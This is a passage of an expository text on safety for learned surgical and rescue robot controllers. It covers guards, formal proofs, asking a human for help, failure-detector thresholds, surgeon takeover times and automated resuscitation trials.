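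The choice of $\alpha$ matters because a real filter acts at intervals. With $\alpha$ at 20 per second, the speed limit 2 mm from the boundary is 40 mm/s. If the filter checks every tenth of a second, a tip moving at that limit travels 4 mm before the next check and ends up 2 mm past the boundary. The inequality was satisfied when the filter checked it, but the guarantee is for continuous checking. In this example, the interval multiplied by $\alpha$ must not exceed 1, and any delay in the arm makes the requirement stricter.

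*Safety in Automated Surgery with the da Vinci Robot* describes controllers with hand-built barrier functions running on a first-generation da Vinci surgical robot.

A guard also changes the situations the learned controller encounters. The surgeons who recorded the live-rabbit demonstrations moved their instruments at up to about 110 mm/s, more than twice the robot's limit, so the team had to slow down the playback of the controller's movements. A controller whose commands are repeatedly cut short can drift into situations its demonstrations didn't cover. A team should therefore run its physical trials with the guard switched on and count the interventions. If the guard intervenes constantly, the system may be safe but unable to finish the operation.

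### A proof that exposed a faulty guard

Guards are simpler than neural networks, but their designers can still get them wrong. *Certifying the Safe Design of a Virtual Fixture Control Algorithm* (Kouskoulas, Renshaw and colleagues, 2013) examines an experimental robot for surgery at the base of the skull. The surgeon and the robot both hold the tool. Before operating, the surgeon marks out a safe working volume with flat boundaries called virtual fixtures. The robot lets the tool move freely in the middle of the volume, resists as the tool nears a boundary, and should stop it there.

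An early version slowed the tool in every direction near a boundary, which made it hard for the surgeon to back away. The developers replaced it with a rule that reduces only the part of the motion at right angles to the boundary. If $v$ is the tool's velocity, $n$ a vector of length 1 pointing to the safe side, $d$ the distance to the boundary and $D$ the thickness of the slow zone, the corrected velocity is

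$$v'=v-\Big(1-\frac{d}{D}\Big)(v\cdot n)\,n .$$

When there were several boundaries, the program applied this correction for each in turn. The designers had noticed that the calculation behaved irregularly where boundaries met at acute angles, but they weren't sure whether this irregularity mattered in practice.

Kouskoulas and colleagues first modelled a robot that reacts instantly, and proved it safe with one boundary in two dimensions. The real robot could take up to 18.2 milliseconds to react, so a fast enough tool could cross the whole slow zone between two decisions. They redesigned the program to predict the tool's path from its position, the surgeon's force and how fast that force was changing, and to slow the tool beforehand if it would otherwise cross the boundary. They also proved this version safe for one boundary.

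The proof failed when there were several boundaries, and the failed attempt produced a counterexample in which correcting for one boundary could push the tool through another. Suppose two boundaries meet at 60 degrees, and the tool is sliding along the first at 10 mm/s towards the corner (numbers chosen here for illustration). The program makes no correction for the first boundary because the tool is moving parallel to it. Close to the corner, the program removes nearly all of the motion towards the second boundary. The remaining motion takes the tool through the first boundary at about 4.3 mm/s, so the tool can leave the safe volume at the edge where the two boundaries meet.

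The corrected program goes back to multiplying. It multiplies the tool's whole velocity by a number between 0 and 1 when the tool is heading for a boundary, and leaves the velocity alone when the tool is moving away. This keeps the improvement the subtracting rule was meant to bring. Shrinking a velocity never changes its direction, so slowing the tool for the second boundary can't turn it towards the first. Kouskoulas and colleagues proved the new program safe for any number of flat boundaries at any angle in three dimensions. The proof has 140 main cases and 156,024 steps, and a laptop took 70 minutes to check it.

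Testing could easily have missed this fault. A team could have run many cadaver operations without a surgeon ever pushing the tool quickly into a sharp corner of the working volume, and each successful run would have made it more confident in a faulty program. The proof attempt also led the team to find the delay problem, which the first, idealised proof had hidden.

The final proof assumes that the factor converting the surgeon's force into speed is constant, though in the actual robot it varies with the force. The proof covers only the tip of the tool, not the shaft. It also takes the boundaries as given, so if the surgeon draws one on the wrong side of a nerve, the robot will keep the tool inside the wrong volume.

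### What guards can enforce

A guard can enforce any rule that it can state in terms of things it measures reliably.

| Rule | What the guard measures | How a patient could still come to harm |
|---|---|---|
| The tip stays out of a region | Joint angles | The tissue moves, or the region is in the wrong place |
| The tip moves slowly near a marked structure | Joint angles and speeds | The tip moves slowly into the wrong tissue |
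| The pull stays below a limit | Force at the instrument | Inflamed tissue tears at a lower force |
| Current flows only when the jaws are closed | Jaw position | The jaws have closed on the wrong tube |

In the rabbit operations, current could flow only if the controller's signal was strong enough, the request came twice in a row, the cutting jaws were closed, the system was armed, and an operator's interlock permitted it. These five yes-or-no conditions have 32 combinations, only one of which allows current through. An engineer can check them all in a few minutes, which nobody could do with the network that makes the request.

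A force limit, like a position limit, needs an allowance for delay. If tissue resists with an extra 0.5 newtons for each millimetre of stretch, and the grasper pulls at 10 mm/s, a guard that takes 0.1 seconds to act will let the force rise 0.5 newtons past the limit. The stiffness depends on the patient, so the guard's designer has to assume the stiffest tissue the robot might meet.

Position limits work best where the anatomy is rigid. Bone at the base of the skull stays where the scan showed it, so a boundary drawn before the operation remains valid, but a bile duct moves when the grasper lifts the gallbladder and when the patient breathes. *Anatomical Mesh-Based Virtual Fixtures for Surgical Robots* (2020) handles complicated shapes better by replacing flat boundaries with detailed surfaces built from a CT scan before the operation or 3D ultrasound during it. On soft tissue, the surface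 must also follow the movement, and the guard must add the tracking error to its margin, which means an extra 3 mm if the tracking is accurate to 3 mm.

No row in the table covers misidentified anatomy, which causes more than 90% of bile duct injuries. For surgeons with an injury rate of 0.4%, a perfect guard against every other cause would only lower the rate to about 0.36%. A learned controller may well make more clumsy movements than a surgeon, in which case the guard would help more, but it still wouldn't stop the controller from cutting the wrong duct.

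A surgeon could mark the ducts on the screen and let the guard keep the blades away from the one that must not be cut. If the surgeon has mistaken one duct for the other, the guard will protect the wrong one. Alternatively, a second neural network could identify the ducts and block the cut when it disagrees with the controller. If each network is wrong in 1 case in 100, and their errors are independent, both are wrong in 1 case in 10,000. If they learned from the same recordings and fail on the same unusual anatomy, both could be wrong in 1 case in 100. The second network is also too complicated to prove correct, so a team would have to test it on patients' anatomy like any other learned component.

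The most useful rule for the cut may be procedural. A guard can keep the clip applier and scissors locked until a surgeon confirms that both tubes are identified. The proof then covers the lock but not the identification, which a person still makes.

### When stopping is dangerous

Many guards stop the robot when something looks wrong. Stopping did no harm at the start of the fourth rabbit operation, but later in an operation it can cause the injury it was meant to prevent.

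A guard that simply stops a surgical tool can harm the patient. A grasper that freezes while holding tissue under tension keeps pulling on it, and the tension rises if the patient breathes in. Scissors that stop halfway through an artery leave it bleeding. Closed jaws that stop with the current still on keep heating the tissue, so the guard has to turn off the current first. In beating-heart surgery, the tool is safe only if it keeps moving with the heart. *Towards Safe Robotic Surgical Systems* proves that the tool stays within an allowed range of distances and orientations relative to the heart's surface, and a motionless tool would leave that range within one heartbeat.

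The fallback therefore has to depend on the step. Before the first clip, the robot can usually open its jaws and withdraw. When the grasper is holding tissue, it may be better to relax the pull gradually without letting go. After a partial cut, the best response may be to keep pressure on the vessel and sound an alarm, which only helps if a surgeon is close enough to respond. For each step, the team has to find the set of states from which the chosen fallback is safe. Some steps may include moments with no safe fallback, and the guard must block such a step unless the conditions for finishing it are already in place.

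### Cheaper proofs about code

Kouskoulas and colleagues proved that an algorithm was safe, but the program that implements it on the robot can still contain errors. *Towards Zero Defect Surgical Robot Systems* describes an earlier proof about the software that passes data between the parts of a surgical robot. The team found flaws in the software, redesigned it, and proved that the new version always delivers fresh and uncorrupted data. A guard depends on such data because, if it combines the tool's new horizontal position with an old vertical one, it could calculate a safe distance for a place where the tool has never been.

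Formal verification historically took years of expert effort, and Kouskoulas and colleagues had to write a script by hand to guide their proof. By late 2026, AI systems could do much of the work. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that, in a collaboration with the company Theorem, its AI model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that people had missed for years.

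Claude wrote proofs covering 239 points at which testers feed data into the libraries, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). The work took a few weeks. The proofs show that for any input smaller than 64 MB, the program finishes without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion. An assertion is a statement in the code that must be true whenever the program reaches it. The core of Rocq, a separate proof-checking program, checked the proofs, so nobody has to trust Claude's reasoning.

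A developer of surgical guards could use the same approach by writing the rule "never send a command that approaches the boundary faster than the limit" as an assertion, then proving that the guard's code obeys it for every possible command from the learned controller. This seems quite feasible for a program as small as a guard. However, Anthropic's proofs assume a program that does one thing at a time, while a robot's software usually runs several programs at once. The data-sharing flaws in the earlier surgical software arose with several programs running at once.

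The 239 proofs also depend on a model of the computer, with a particular type of processor, a fixed amount of memory and a description of how the operating system behaves. People designed all of these and can write down the rules that govern them. Metz, in *Cyber Defence*, notes that someone must specify how a program should behave before an AI system can prove that it does. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, make a similar point from inside the verification industry, where the bottleneck has moved to writing specifications and choosing models and assumptions as proofs have become easier to produce.

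For a surgical guard, those assumptions include how far a duct moves with each breath, how accurately the cameras can follow it, and how much force it can take. A patient's body has no design specifications, so these figures have to be measured, and they vary from one patient to the next. An AI system could already prove that a guard never lets the grasper pull with more than 2 newtons, but only physical tests on inflamed ducts can show whether they tear at that force.

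## Handing control to a person when the controller is unsure

A guard can stop an instrument without waiting for anyone, but it can't distinguish one duct from another. A surgeon usually can, so a controller could instead hand control to the surgeon whenever it is unsure. That helps only if the controller can detect when it is unsure and the surgeon has time to act. Most of the theory is about detecting when to ask, and researchers have studied how much time a person needs much less.

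### The Heaven or Hell problem

Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, reduce the difficulty to a single choice, the "Heaven or Hell" problem. A program must choose between two actions, one leading to high rewards forever and the other to low rewards forever. It has no information about either action and can learn what one does only by taking it, after which it can never go back.

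A cleverer program wouldn't do any better. Suppose it picks the first action with probability $p$. It ends up in Hell with probability $1-p$ if the first action is the good one, and with probability $p$ if the second is. One of these numbers is at least a half, so for any program there is a version of the problem with at least a 50% chance of ruin.

Cutting one of two unidentified tubes is much the same problem. Restarts would solve it, and so would knowing the anatomy in advance. A mentor, meaning a supervisor who shows the program what they would do whenever it asks, would also solve it, and the program would need to ask only once.

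In longer tasks, having a mentor isn't always enough. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, prove that in the worst case, a program either keeps asking for help or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would. But they also show that if the mentor follows a rule from a known family, and that family is simple enough to learn when mistakes are harmless, a program can learn the rule even when mistakes are irreparable, as long as it can ask for help.

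### Acting only where the models agree

The learner that Cohen and colleagues proposed for tasks without restarts works as follows:

1. Start with a list of models of the expert. Each model gives a probability to every action in every situation, and has a weight that reflects how plausible it is.
2. Each time the expert acts, raise the weights of the models that gave that action a high probability, and lower the others.
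3. Rank the models by weight. Keep each one whose weight is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined weight of itself and all the models above it.
4. For each action, find the lowest probability that any of the kept models gives it. Take the action with that probability.
5. The lowest probabilities usually add up to less than 1. With the remaining probability, call the expert, who chooses the action.

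In an invented case with two models and two actions, the learner observes a partly exposed tube and initially weights both models equally.

| | Clip the tube | Keep dissecting |
|---|---|---|
| Model A of the surgeon | 90% | 10% |
| Model B of the surgeon | 0% | 100% |
| Lowest probability | 0% | 10% |

The learner keeps dissecting with probability 10% and calls the surgeon with probability 90%. It never clips the tube by itself, because model B gives that action zero probability. If the surgeon clips the tube, model B is ruled out and the learner can then act on model A alone. If the surgeon keeps dissecting, model A's weight falls from 1/2 to 1/11. If the surgeon does so again in the same situation, the weight falls to 1/101. With $\alpha$ set to 0.02, the learner then drops model A and stops calling the surgeon.

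The learner could be wrong to drop model A, because even if A is true, the surgeon will keep dissecting twice in a row 1% of the time. Cohen and colleagues prove that the learner keeps the true model throughout with probability at least $1-\alpha/w$, where $w$ is that model's starting weight. Here that bound is 96%.

While the true model is on the kept list, the learner never takes an action by itself with a higher probability than the expert would. An action that the expert would never take therefore has probability zero. For bad events that the expert causes occasionally, they prove a limit. If an event $B$ happens within $t$ steps with probability $P$ when the expert does everything, then the probability that it happens under the learner, with the true model still on the list, is at most

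$$\frac{t^2 s}{\left(\ln\dfrac{t^2 s}{27P}-3\ln\ln\!\Big(1+\dfrac{t^{2/3}s^{1/3}}{3P^{1/3}}\Big)\right)^{3}},\qquad s=\frac{|\mathcal A|}{\alpha^{3}}\Big(\frac{24}{w}+12\Big),$$

where $|\mathcal A|$ is the number of actions. The theorem assumes that the list contains an exact model of the expert. It also assumes that neither the expert nor the surroundings respond to who chose the earlier actions.

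The limit goes to zero as $P$ does, but extremely slowly. In the two-model example, $s$ is 15 million, and even for a single step the limit drops below 1 only when $P$ is less than about $10^{-107}$. Surgeons' 0.4% rate of bile duct injury is far higher than that, so the theorem gives no useful limit on injuries. It is better read as a proof that safe imitation without restarts is possible in principle.

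The algorithm does far better in a toy problem than the theorem guarantees. An imaginary travel agent recommends restaurants to three clients by choosing four yes-or-no features, such as whether the restaurant needs a Michelin star. A client leaves for good once the recommendations make it clear that someone is misjudging their taste. The learner starts with 531,441 candidate models of the agent. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, it called the agent about 487 times per run on average, and no client ever left. Since a client needs a recommendation on only three steps in eight, the learner called the agent for about 4% of the real decisions. However, the candidates included the true model by construction, and nobody can be sure that a list of candidates includes an exact model of a surgeon.

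### Learning from similar situations

Plaut and colleagues rely on similarity between situations. Suppose $n$ numbers are enough to describe a situation, so that each situation is a point in $n$-dimensional space. Let $\mu(s,a)$ be the chance of avoiding catastrophe when taking action $a$ in situation $s$, and let $m(s)$ be the mentor's action there. They assume that

$$\big|\mu(s,m(s))-\mu(s,m(s'))\big|\le L\,\lVert s-s'\rVert ,$$

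so following advice given in a slightly different situation $s'$ can add only a little danger.

The learner first gets a proposed action from an ordinary learning algorithm. It then looks for the most similar earlier situation in which it asked for help and the mentor took that same action. If that situation is close enough to the current one, the learner takes the proposed action. Otherwise, it asks the mentor for help. It also asks at random now and then to improve its proposals.

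Plaut and colleagues prove that over $T$ steps, the number of calls and the regret both grow no faster than about

$$T^{\frac{2n+1}{2n+2}} .$$

Regret is how much less total reward the learner earns than a mentor who starts in the same place and acts alone throughout. It therefore includes the reward lost by entering Hell, even if the learner then does as well there as anyone could. Because the exponent is below 1, the average regret per step and the rate of calls both fall towards zero.

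The bound on average regret falls very slowly when the number of dimensions, $n$, is large. It shrinks in proportion to $T^{-1/(2n+2)}$, so halving it takes $2^{2n+2}$ times as long, ignoring a logarithmic factor. That is 16 times as long with one dimension and $2^{22}$, or about four million, times as long with ten. With ten dimensions, a bound that the learner reached in a day would take more than 11,000 years to halve. Describing an inflamed abdomen would probably take many more than ten numbers.

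Plaut and colleagues write that their algorithm isn't ready for practical use. Starting from recorded demonstrations would help a lot, because the learner would no longer have to explore the whole space by asking for help. A harder problem is that the learner has to measure the distance between situations perfectly. This amounts to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, and engineers have only imperfect ones.

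### Setting the threshold for an alarm

A typical detector computes a score several times a second while the robot works. The score might measure how unusual the camera image is, or how much the outputs of several copies of the controller differ. When the score crosses a threshold, the system raises an alarm.

Many developers set the threshold by conformal prediction, a statistical method that needs no examples of failure. The simplest version goes like this:

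1. Run the controller until it has succeeded $N$ times, and note the highest score in each successful run.
2. Choose an acceptable false-alarm rate $\delta$.
3. Sort the $N$ peaks from lowest to highest and use the one in position $(N+1)(1-\delta)$, rounded up, as the threshold.

With 19 successful runs and a target of 5%, the position is 20 × 0.95 = 19, so the threshold is the highest of the 19 peaks. If the next successful run comes from the same conditions, its peak is equally likely to hold any rank among the 20, so it has at most a 1 in 20 chance of exceeding the threshold. This holds for any score, however crude. A target of 1% would require at least 99 successful runs.

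The guarantee holds on average over all the sets of 19 runs the team might have collected. An unlucky set gives a threshold that is too low, and about one set in seven leads to a false-alarm rate above 10%. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) also describes the single threshold as conservative. If scores naturally jump during a grasp, a threshold high enough to allow for the jump will be too lax for the rest of the task. A threshold that varies during the run can be tighter.

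More importantly, the guarantee covers only false alarms during successful runs. A detector that never raised an alarm would satisfy it.

It also depends on exchangeability, meaning that swapping the new run with any calibration run would not change the probabilities. A new patient or a new endoscope can break this condition. Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, tested the effect of such changes. In simulation, their thresholds still worked after they moved a camera by 10 cm mid-run. On a real robot that folded towels and wiped up spills, they started with a crumpled towel and a stray spatula, or used a towel of a new colour. With thresholds from the familiar setting, most detectors got worse, and some flagged nearly every run as a failure, including the successful ones. Recalibrating on successful runs in the new setting helped, but a surgical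 team has no earlier runs on a new patient.

A change can also push scores down and hide failures, and conformal prediction gives no protection against that.

*Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues, 2026) sets the threshold to meet two targets at once: a maximum rate of false alarms and a minimum rate of failures caught before they begin. This calibration needs recorded failures. The method gives no threshold when the data can't support both targets, which happened in 4 to 7 of 14 tests, depending on the targets. When it gave one, both targets held on familiar tasks every time. On unfamiliar tasks, the false-alarm target held in 40–86% of cases, compared with at most 21% for thresholds from conformal prediction. It is much more useful for a hospital to learn before an operation that the method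 can't set a threshold than to be given one that doesn't work.

### How many failures the detectors catch

The best surgical results come from Huang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling*. They trained controllers from demonstrations for four tasks, two in simulation and two on a physical da Vinci Research Kit with synthetic tissue. Their detector uses a world model trained only on successful demonstrations. It scores how poorly the latest image fits what should have followed from the previous images and the commanded movements.

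With a camera mounted on the instrument, the detector caught 306 of 320 failed runs and raised false alarms in 2 of 80 successful ones. With a fixed camera, it raised no false alarms but caught only 148 of the failures. The difference matters for gallbladder surgery because the instrument cameras used with *SRT-H* were too bulky for keyhole ports. With the instrument camera, the detector caught 99% of the failures the researchers staged, such as forcing the gripper open, but 88% of the controllers' own mistakes.

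Detectors do much worse on unfamiliar tasks. Podolinsky and colleagues average the share of failures caught over all false-alarm rates from 0 to 40%, counting an alarm only if it comes by the time the failure begins. Flagging runs at random from the start would score 20% on this measure. On a real robot, their detector scored 47.6% on familiar tasks and 25.8% on unfamiliar ones, barely better than random.

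Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms when failures are rare. Suppose the instrument-camera detector had the same rates in whole operations, and the controller injured the bile duct in 0.4% of them. In 1,000 operations, the detector would raise about 4 true alarms and 25 false ones. A surgeon who has checked six false alarms in a row may check the next alarm less carefully.

That calculation is also optimistic, because it assumes the detector could identify a wrong cut. Huang and colleagues designed theirs for failures of execution, such as a dropped needle or a slipping grasp. A controller that has chosen the wrong duct may clip and cut it with ordinary movements, and the images will match what its commands should produce. An unusual arrangement of ducts might raise the score of a detector that looks for unfamiliar images, but the literature to late 2026 appears to contain no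 test of this on cases where the wrong duct was chosen.

### Asking before anything has gone wrong

Thompson, Koe and colleagues (2025), in *Early Failure Detection in Autonomous Surgical Soft-Tissue Manipulation via Uncertainty Quantification*, tested the whole system, including the person. A da Vinci Research Kit had to pull a piece of chicken or beef into a given shape. Its controller had learned from random movements in a simulator, not from demonstrations. The team trained five copies of the controller and measured how much their proposed movements differed.

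The change in disagreement among the five copies after the first movement predicted failure, but the amount of disagreement was a poor predictor. In successful runs, the copies quickly began to agree more closely. If they didn't, the robot signaled for a person to take over and finish by remote control.

Working alone, the controller failed in 21 of 40 trials. With the rule based on disagreement about position, the robot asked for help in 19 of those 21 and the person completed the task each time, so only two trials failed. The robot also asked for help in 4 of the 19 trials where it would have succeeded alone. With a stricter rule that also used disagreement about rotation, the robot missed only one failure but asked for help needlessly nine times.

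Thompson and colleagues point out that a needless request can cause a failure elsewhere, for instance if the surgeon is also watching another patient. Which rule is better depends on the probability $q$ of such a failure. The expected number of failures is $2+4q$ with the first rule and $1+9q$ with the stricter one, so the stricter rule is better if $q$ is below 20%. If the surgeon is looking after a single patient, $q$ is almost certainly below that.

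The team did not need to adjust the thresholds when it switched from chicken to beef. But on a new two-arm task, the position rule triggered a request for help in 7 of 10 trials, when only one of the trials needed it.

These results are encouraging, but nothing in the task was urgent. The robot asked for help after one movement, and the tissue stayed where it was until the person was ready. Thompson and colleagues didn't measure how long the person took to take over, though the delay hardly mattered in their task.

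### Whether there is time to take over

The theorems also leave out the time a person needs. In both algorithms, the learner asks, the expert answers, and only then does anything else happen. During an operation, the tissue keeps moving and a vessel keeps bleeding while the surgeon works out what is wrong. A hand-over prevents harm only if

$$t_{\text{alarm}}+t_{\text{person}}+t_{\text{robot}}<t_{\text{harm}},$$

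where all the times start from the moment things begin to go wrong.

For the first term, Huang and colleagues measured an average of 0.98 seconds from the start of a failure to the alarm with the instrument camera, counting only alarms raised after the failure had begun. The delay ranged from 0.07 seconds for simulated blood on the lens to 3.4 seconds when a needle started in an unfamiliar position. *FailureSpot* (2026), a detector for general-purpose robot controllers, raises its alarms before the average time at which failures begin. This is promising, but many individual alarms could still come too late.

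The person's response time is the least certain. Someone waiting for a signal can press a button within a few tenths of a second, but taking over also requires understanding the situation and choosing what to do. Most measurements come from drivers in simulators, who typically need two or three seconds to take back control from an automated car. Some need more than ten, especially if they were doing something else and nothing seems urgent. There appear to be no comparable measurements for surgeons taking over from a learned controller.

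If an attentive surgeon needs one second to respond, and the arms lag about 0.29 seconds behind their commands, as in the rabbit study, the total delay is 0.98 + 1 + 0.29, or about 2.3 seconds. In that time an instrument moving at the system's limit of 50 mm/s travels 113 mm, and one moving at 5 mm/s travels 11 mm, which is more than the width of a normal bile duct. Scissors that are already closing will have finished, so a surgeon who takes over can correct a slow retraction or a weak grasp but can't stop a cut that has started.

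A failing run may also become unrecoverable before anything looks wrong. In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) used a simulator to look for the last moment at which a failing run could still succeed. They saved the simulator's state every few steps and restarted it many times from each saved state. After a restart, the controller either carried on or first went through a fixed recovery routine of pausing, sometimes letting go, and backing away. They counted a state as recoverable if roughly half of the restarts from it succeeded.

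Of one controller's 66 failed runs, only 14 contained a state from which the controller could still have succeeded by carrying on. Allowing the recovery routine as well raised this to 34. In runs where the robot later dropped the object, the last recoverable state typically came 34 steps before the drop. Among runs that had both an alarm and a state from which carrying on could still have worked, every detector raised its alarm too late more than half the time. This was partly because the chance to recover disappeared so early that alarms at random times would have been late in about 73% of such runs for the same controller.

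A surgeon could surely save some runs that a fixed routine can't, so these figures may underestimate the benefit of handing over to a person. On the other hand, every failure in the study was a robot running out of time on a household task, and none involved cutting.

Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues also show that an accurate alarm can do more harm than good. If each alarm makes the robot start again, even a detector that spots every failure immediately is worth using only if its false-alarm rate stays below about 2–3%. One detector set for a 5% false-alarm rate reached 26.5% on new tasks. A false alarm has different consequences in surgery, where a surgeon may need only a few seconds to look at the screen and let the robot continue.

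For an irreversible step, a lock that only the surgeon can release avoids the time problem. Nothing gets worse while the controller waits with its instruments clear of the tissue, so $t_{\text{harm}}$ is long and the surgeon can take two seconds or two minutes. The lock also applies whether or not the controller is unsure, so it doesn't rely on a detector that could miss a confident mistake. Releasing it takes some of the surgeon's time in every operation, but only a small part of the total.

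### The surgeon at the console

Surgery is a favourable case for handing over control. The surgeon is already in the room, sees the same image the controller uses, and can have both hands on the controls. In the rabbit study, the surgeon had to press a key at the start of each phase, which gave them a reason to keep watching. The controller never ran for more than 35 seconds in one operation. A driver reading a phone in an automated car is much less prepared to take over, and in some emergencies there may be no second operator.

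These advantages shrink as the controllers improve. A surgeon can easily concentrate for 35 seconds, but will find it hard to watch a robot closely for an hour when it has made no mistakes in the last hundred operations. Hospitals will also want surgeons to supervise several robots at once, because a robot that occupies a surgeon full-time saves little labour. A surgeon may then need to look at an unfamiliar image and work out which patient it shows and what the robot has already done.

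Surgeons who take over only when the controller is unsure may gradually lose skill, because they get less practice and get it on the hardest cases. Trainees may never do enough easy operations to become good at difficult ones. The theorems leave this out, because Plaut and colleagues assume that the mentor follows a fixed rule. Cohen and colleagues prove a limit on bad events, but their proof assumes that the expert's behaviour does not depend on how often the learner has called. If surgeons get worse because the calls become rarer, that assumption is false, and the learner will rely on someone less skilled than the expert it learned from.

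One remedy would be for a hospital to pick some operations at random, including easy ones, and have surgeons do them entirely by hand. This resembles the random questions in Plaut and colleagues' algorithm. The surgeons would stay in practice, and recordings of the operations would give the controller new demonstrations on ordinary patients.

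## Emergency response without time or a second operator

In surgery, a controller can usually hold its instruments still while a surgeon checks the screen. Emergency crews often have neither the time to pause nor a second operator to check. A hospital can also scan a patient beforehand and postpone the operation if the anatomy looks unusual, but a rescue robot first encounters a collapsed stairwell on the day it has to climb it, and the next building will collapse differently. Concrete, smoke or jamming can cut the link to a remote operator, leaving nobody to take over. Stopping isn't a safe fallback either, because a bleeding casualty keeps losing blood while the robot waits.

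### When doing nothing also does harm

Suppose a casualty would die without help with probability $d$. A robot saves a fraction $s$ of the casualties who would otherwise die, but kills a fraction $h$ of those who would otherwise live. The death rate with the robot is then

$$d(1-s)+(1-d)h,$$

which is lower than $d$ whenever

$$h<\frac{s\,d}{1-d}.$$

DARPA's *Medics Autonomously Stopping Hemorrhage* (2025), a call for proposals from the US military's advanced research agency, gives a realistic value for $d$. It sets targets for robots that stop bleeding inside the torso, to be tested on injured animals with a baseline survival of 50%. If a robot saved 30% of those that would die and killed 10% of those that would live (numbers invented for illustration), 40 in 100 would die instead of 50. The robot would be worth using even though it killed five that would have lived. But if an available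 surgeon would lose only 10 in 100, using the robot instead would result in 30 more deaths.

The amount of harm that is tolerable falls quickly as the casualty's own chances improve. For a robot that saves 30% of those who would otherwise die:

| Deaths without help | Highest tolerable rate of fatal harm to those who would live |
|---|---|
| 50% | 30% |
| 20% | 7.5% |
| 5% | 1.6% |
| 0.1% | 0.03% |

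Someone still has to measure $s$ and $h$, because a robot that clamps the wrong vessel may do harm without saving anyone. The value of $d$ is uncertain too. DARPA notes that in recent wars, more than 10% of the people evacuated for suspected torso bleeding turned out not to have it. Any injury the robot caused these people would bring them no benefit. Patients also usually get some care without the robot, since a medic can give blood and arrange evacuation. And if commanders trust the robot enough to station surgeons further away, $d$ may rise.

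Collecting the evidence can take fewer trials, though. If half of untreated animals die, the chance that five in a row would survive with a useless robot is only 3%, whereas showing that a robot matches surgeons' rate of bile duct injury takes hundreds of trials. A handful of trials is enough only when the benefit is large. If a robot reduced deaths from 50% to 40%, the team would need about 150 animals for an 80% chance of detecting the improvement, even if they knew the untreated death rate exactly.

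### Automated fluids and blood-pressure drugs

The best-tested automation for bleeding casualties replaces lost fluid, but someone else must treat the wound. *In vivo evaluation of an adaptive resuscitation controller* (Snider, Vega and colleagues, 2024) tested a US Army system that reads a pig's blood pressure and controls a pump. The system infuses a known volume, measures how far the pressure rises, estimates how much more the animal needs and adjusts the flow. Engineers designed this procedure, rather than having the system learn it from demonstrations, and tuned it on data from earlier animal experiments.

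The team bled 15 anaesthetised pigs until their average arterial pressure fell to 35 mmHg. Three died during this first bleed, before the controller started, probably because of a monitoring catheter. In the other 12, the controller infused whole blood and reached its target of about 65 mmHg in two minutes on average. It then kept all 12 alive for two hours, mostly with salt solution. Even with no failures in 12 pigs, the true failure rate could be as high as 26%.

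The researchers then bled the same 12 pigs again and gave them only salt solution. This was the closest they could get to a restart, but the animals were no longer in their original condition. Eleven survived the next two hours, and one had heart failure while the controller was infusing fluid at a high rate. Snider and colleagues explain that the controller is designed only to reach the target pressure, so it keeps adding fluid even when the pressure has stopped responding. In two of the pigs, the pressure in the large veins rose too high during the second treatment, and the team lowered the target, which an unattended system would need a rule to do.

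Another rule might be to give a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure by narrowing the vessels. Lopez, Marrero Bermudez and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison of Controller Logics for Automating Vasopressor Administration*, compared ten vasopressor controllers on a bench of pumps, tubes and fluid columns that imitates an animal's response. Some overshot the target and others never reached it, and the team chose three for further testing. Bench testing reduces the need for large-animal studies, which slow development when every adjustment relies on them (Berard, Lopez and colleagues, 2026). *Closed-loop automated critical care as proof-of-concept study for resuscitation* reports that a system controlling both fluids and vasopressors kept five live pigs within a narrow blood pressure range about 77% of the time.

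Some of these systems use human expertise or machine learning, so they are easy to confuse with imitation learning. In *Automated closed-loop resuscitation of multiple hemorrhages*, Marques, Ford and colleagues (2017) tested on sheep a controller that used fuzzy logic, a way of writing an expert's rules of thumb as calculations. One of the designs that Lopez and colleagues compared used a neural network's learning method to tune its rules, but it learned from data on how pigs responded to a drug, not on how doctors chose the dose. None of these results is evidence that a controller trained to copy doctors would work.

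### What the FDA asks of automatic treatment

The US FDA's guidance *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023) covers systems like these, which measure something in the body, such as blood pressure, and automatically adjust a drug, fluid or other treatment to control it. The FDA mentions that such devices could help in emergency response. Its recommendations are not binding, but they address several problems that the pig experiments exposed.

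Manufacturers should consider limits on the dose, the total given and how fast the dose can change. They should also design a fallback for each fault. If a sensor comes loose, for example, the device might continue at a preset rate while it alerts the user, because stopping could be worse. The FDA also warns that a device can hide a patient's decline by compensating for it. A bleeding casualty's blood pressure may look steady only because the pump keeps running faster, so the display should show how much fluid the device has given.

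If a manufacturer relies on a user to notice danger and intervene, the FDA wants user tests showing that this safeguard is adequate. The design must allow for the user's reaction time. A medic with ten casualties may not look at a given pump for half an hour, so a test with one attentive nurse per patient would provide little evidence about that use.

The FDA's guidance describes testing with animal studies, fully simulated trials and benches that connect the real device to a simulated patient, but it gives no specific recommendations for machine learning. A manufacturer with a learned controller should describe how the controller was trained and show that the data represent the intended patients, then discuss the test plan with the agency. A robot that clamps an artery is probably outside the guidance, since it doesn't adjust a treatment to control a measured variable.

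### Robots to stop the bleeding

DARPA's call for proposals concerns the harder job of finding a bleed in the abdomen or pelvis and closing it without a surgeon. A medic may position the equipment and give blood, but the robot must locate the bleed and decide whether and how to treat it. In the first two years, teams must detect bleeding so that more than 90% of positive results and more than 90% of negative results are correct, and identify the right vessel or organ more than 90% of the time. By the end of the third year, the robot must stop the bleeding within an hour and keep the blood that collects inside the animal's body below 30% of its total blood volume for 48 hours.

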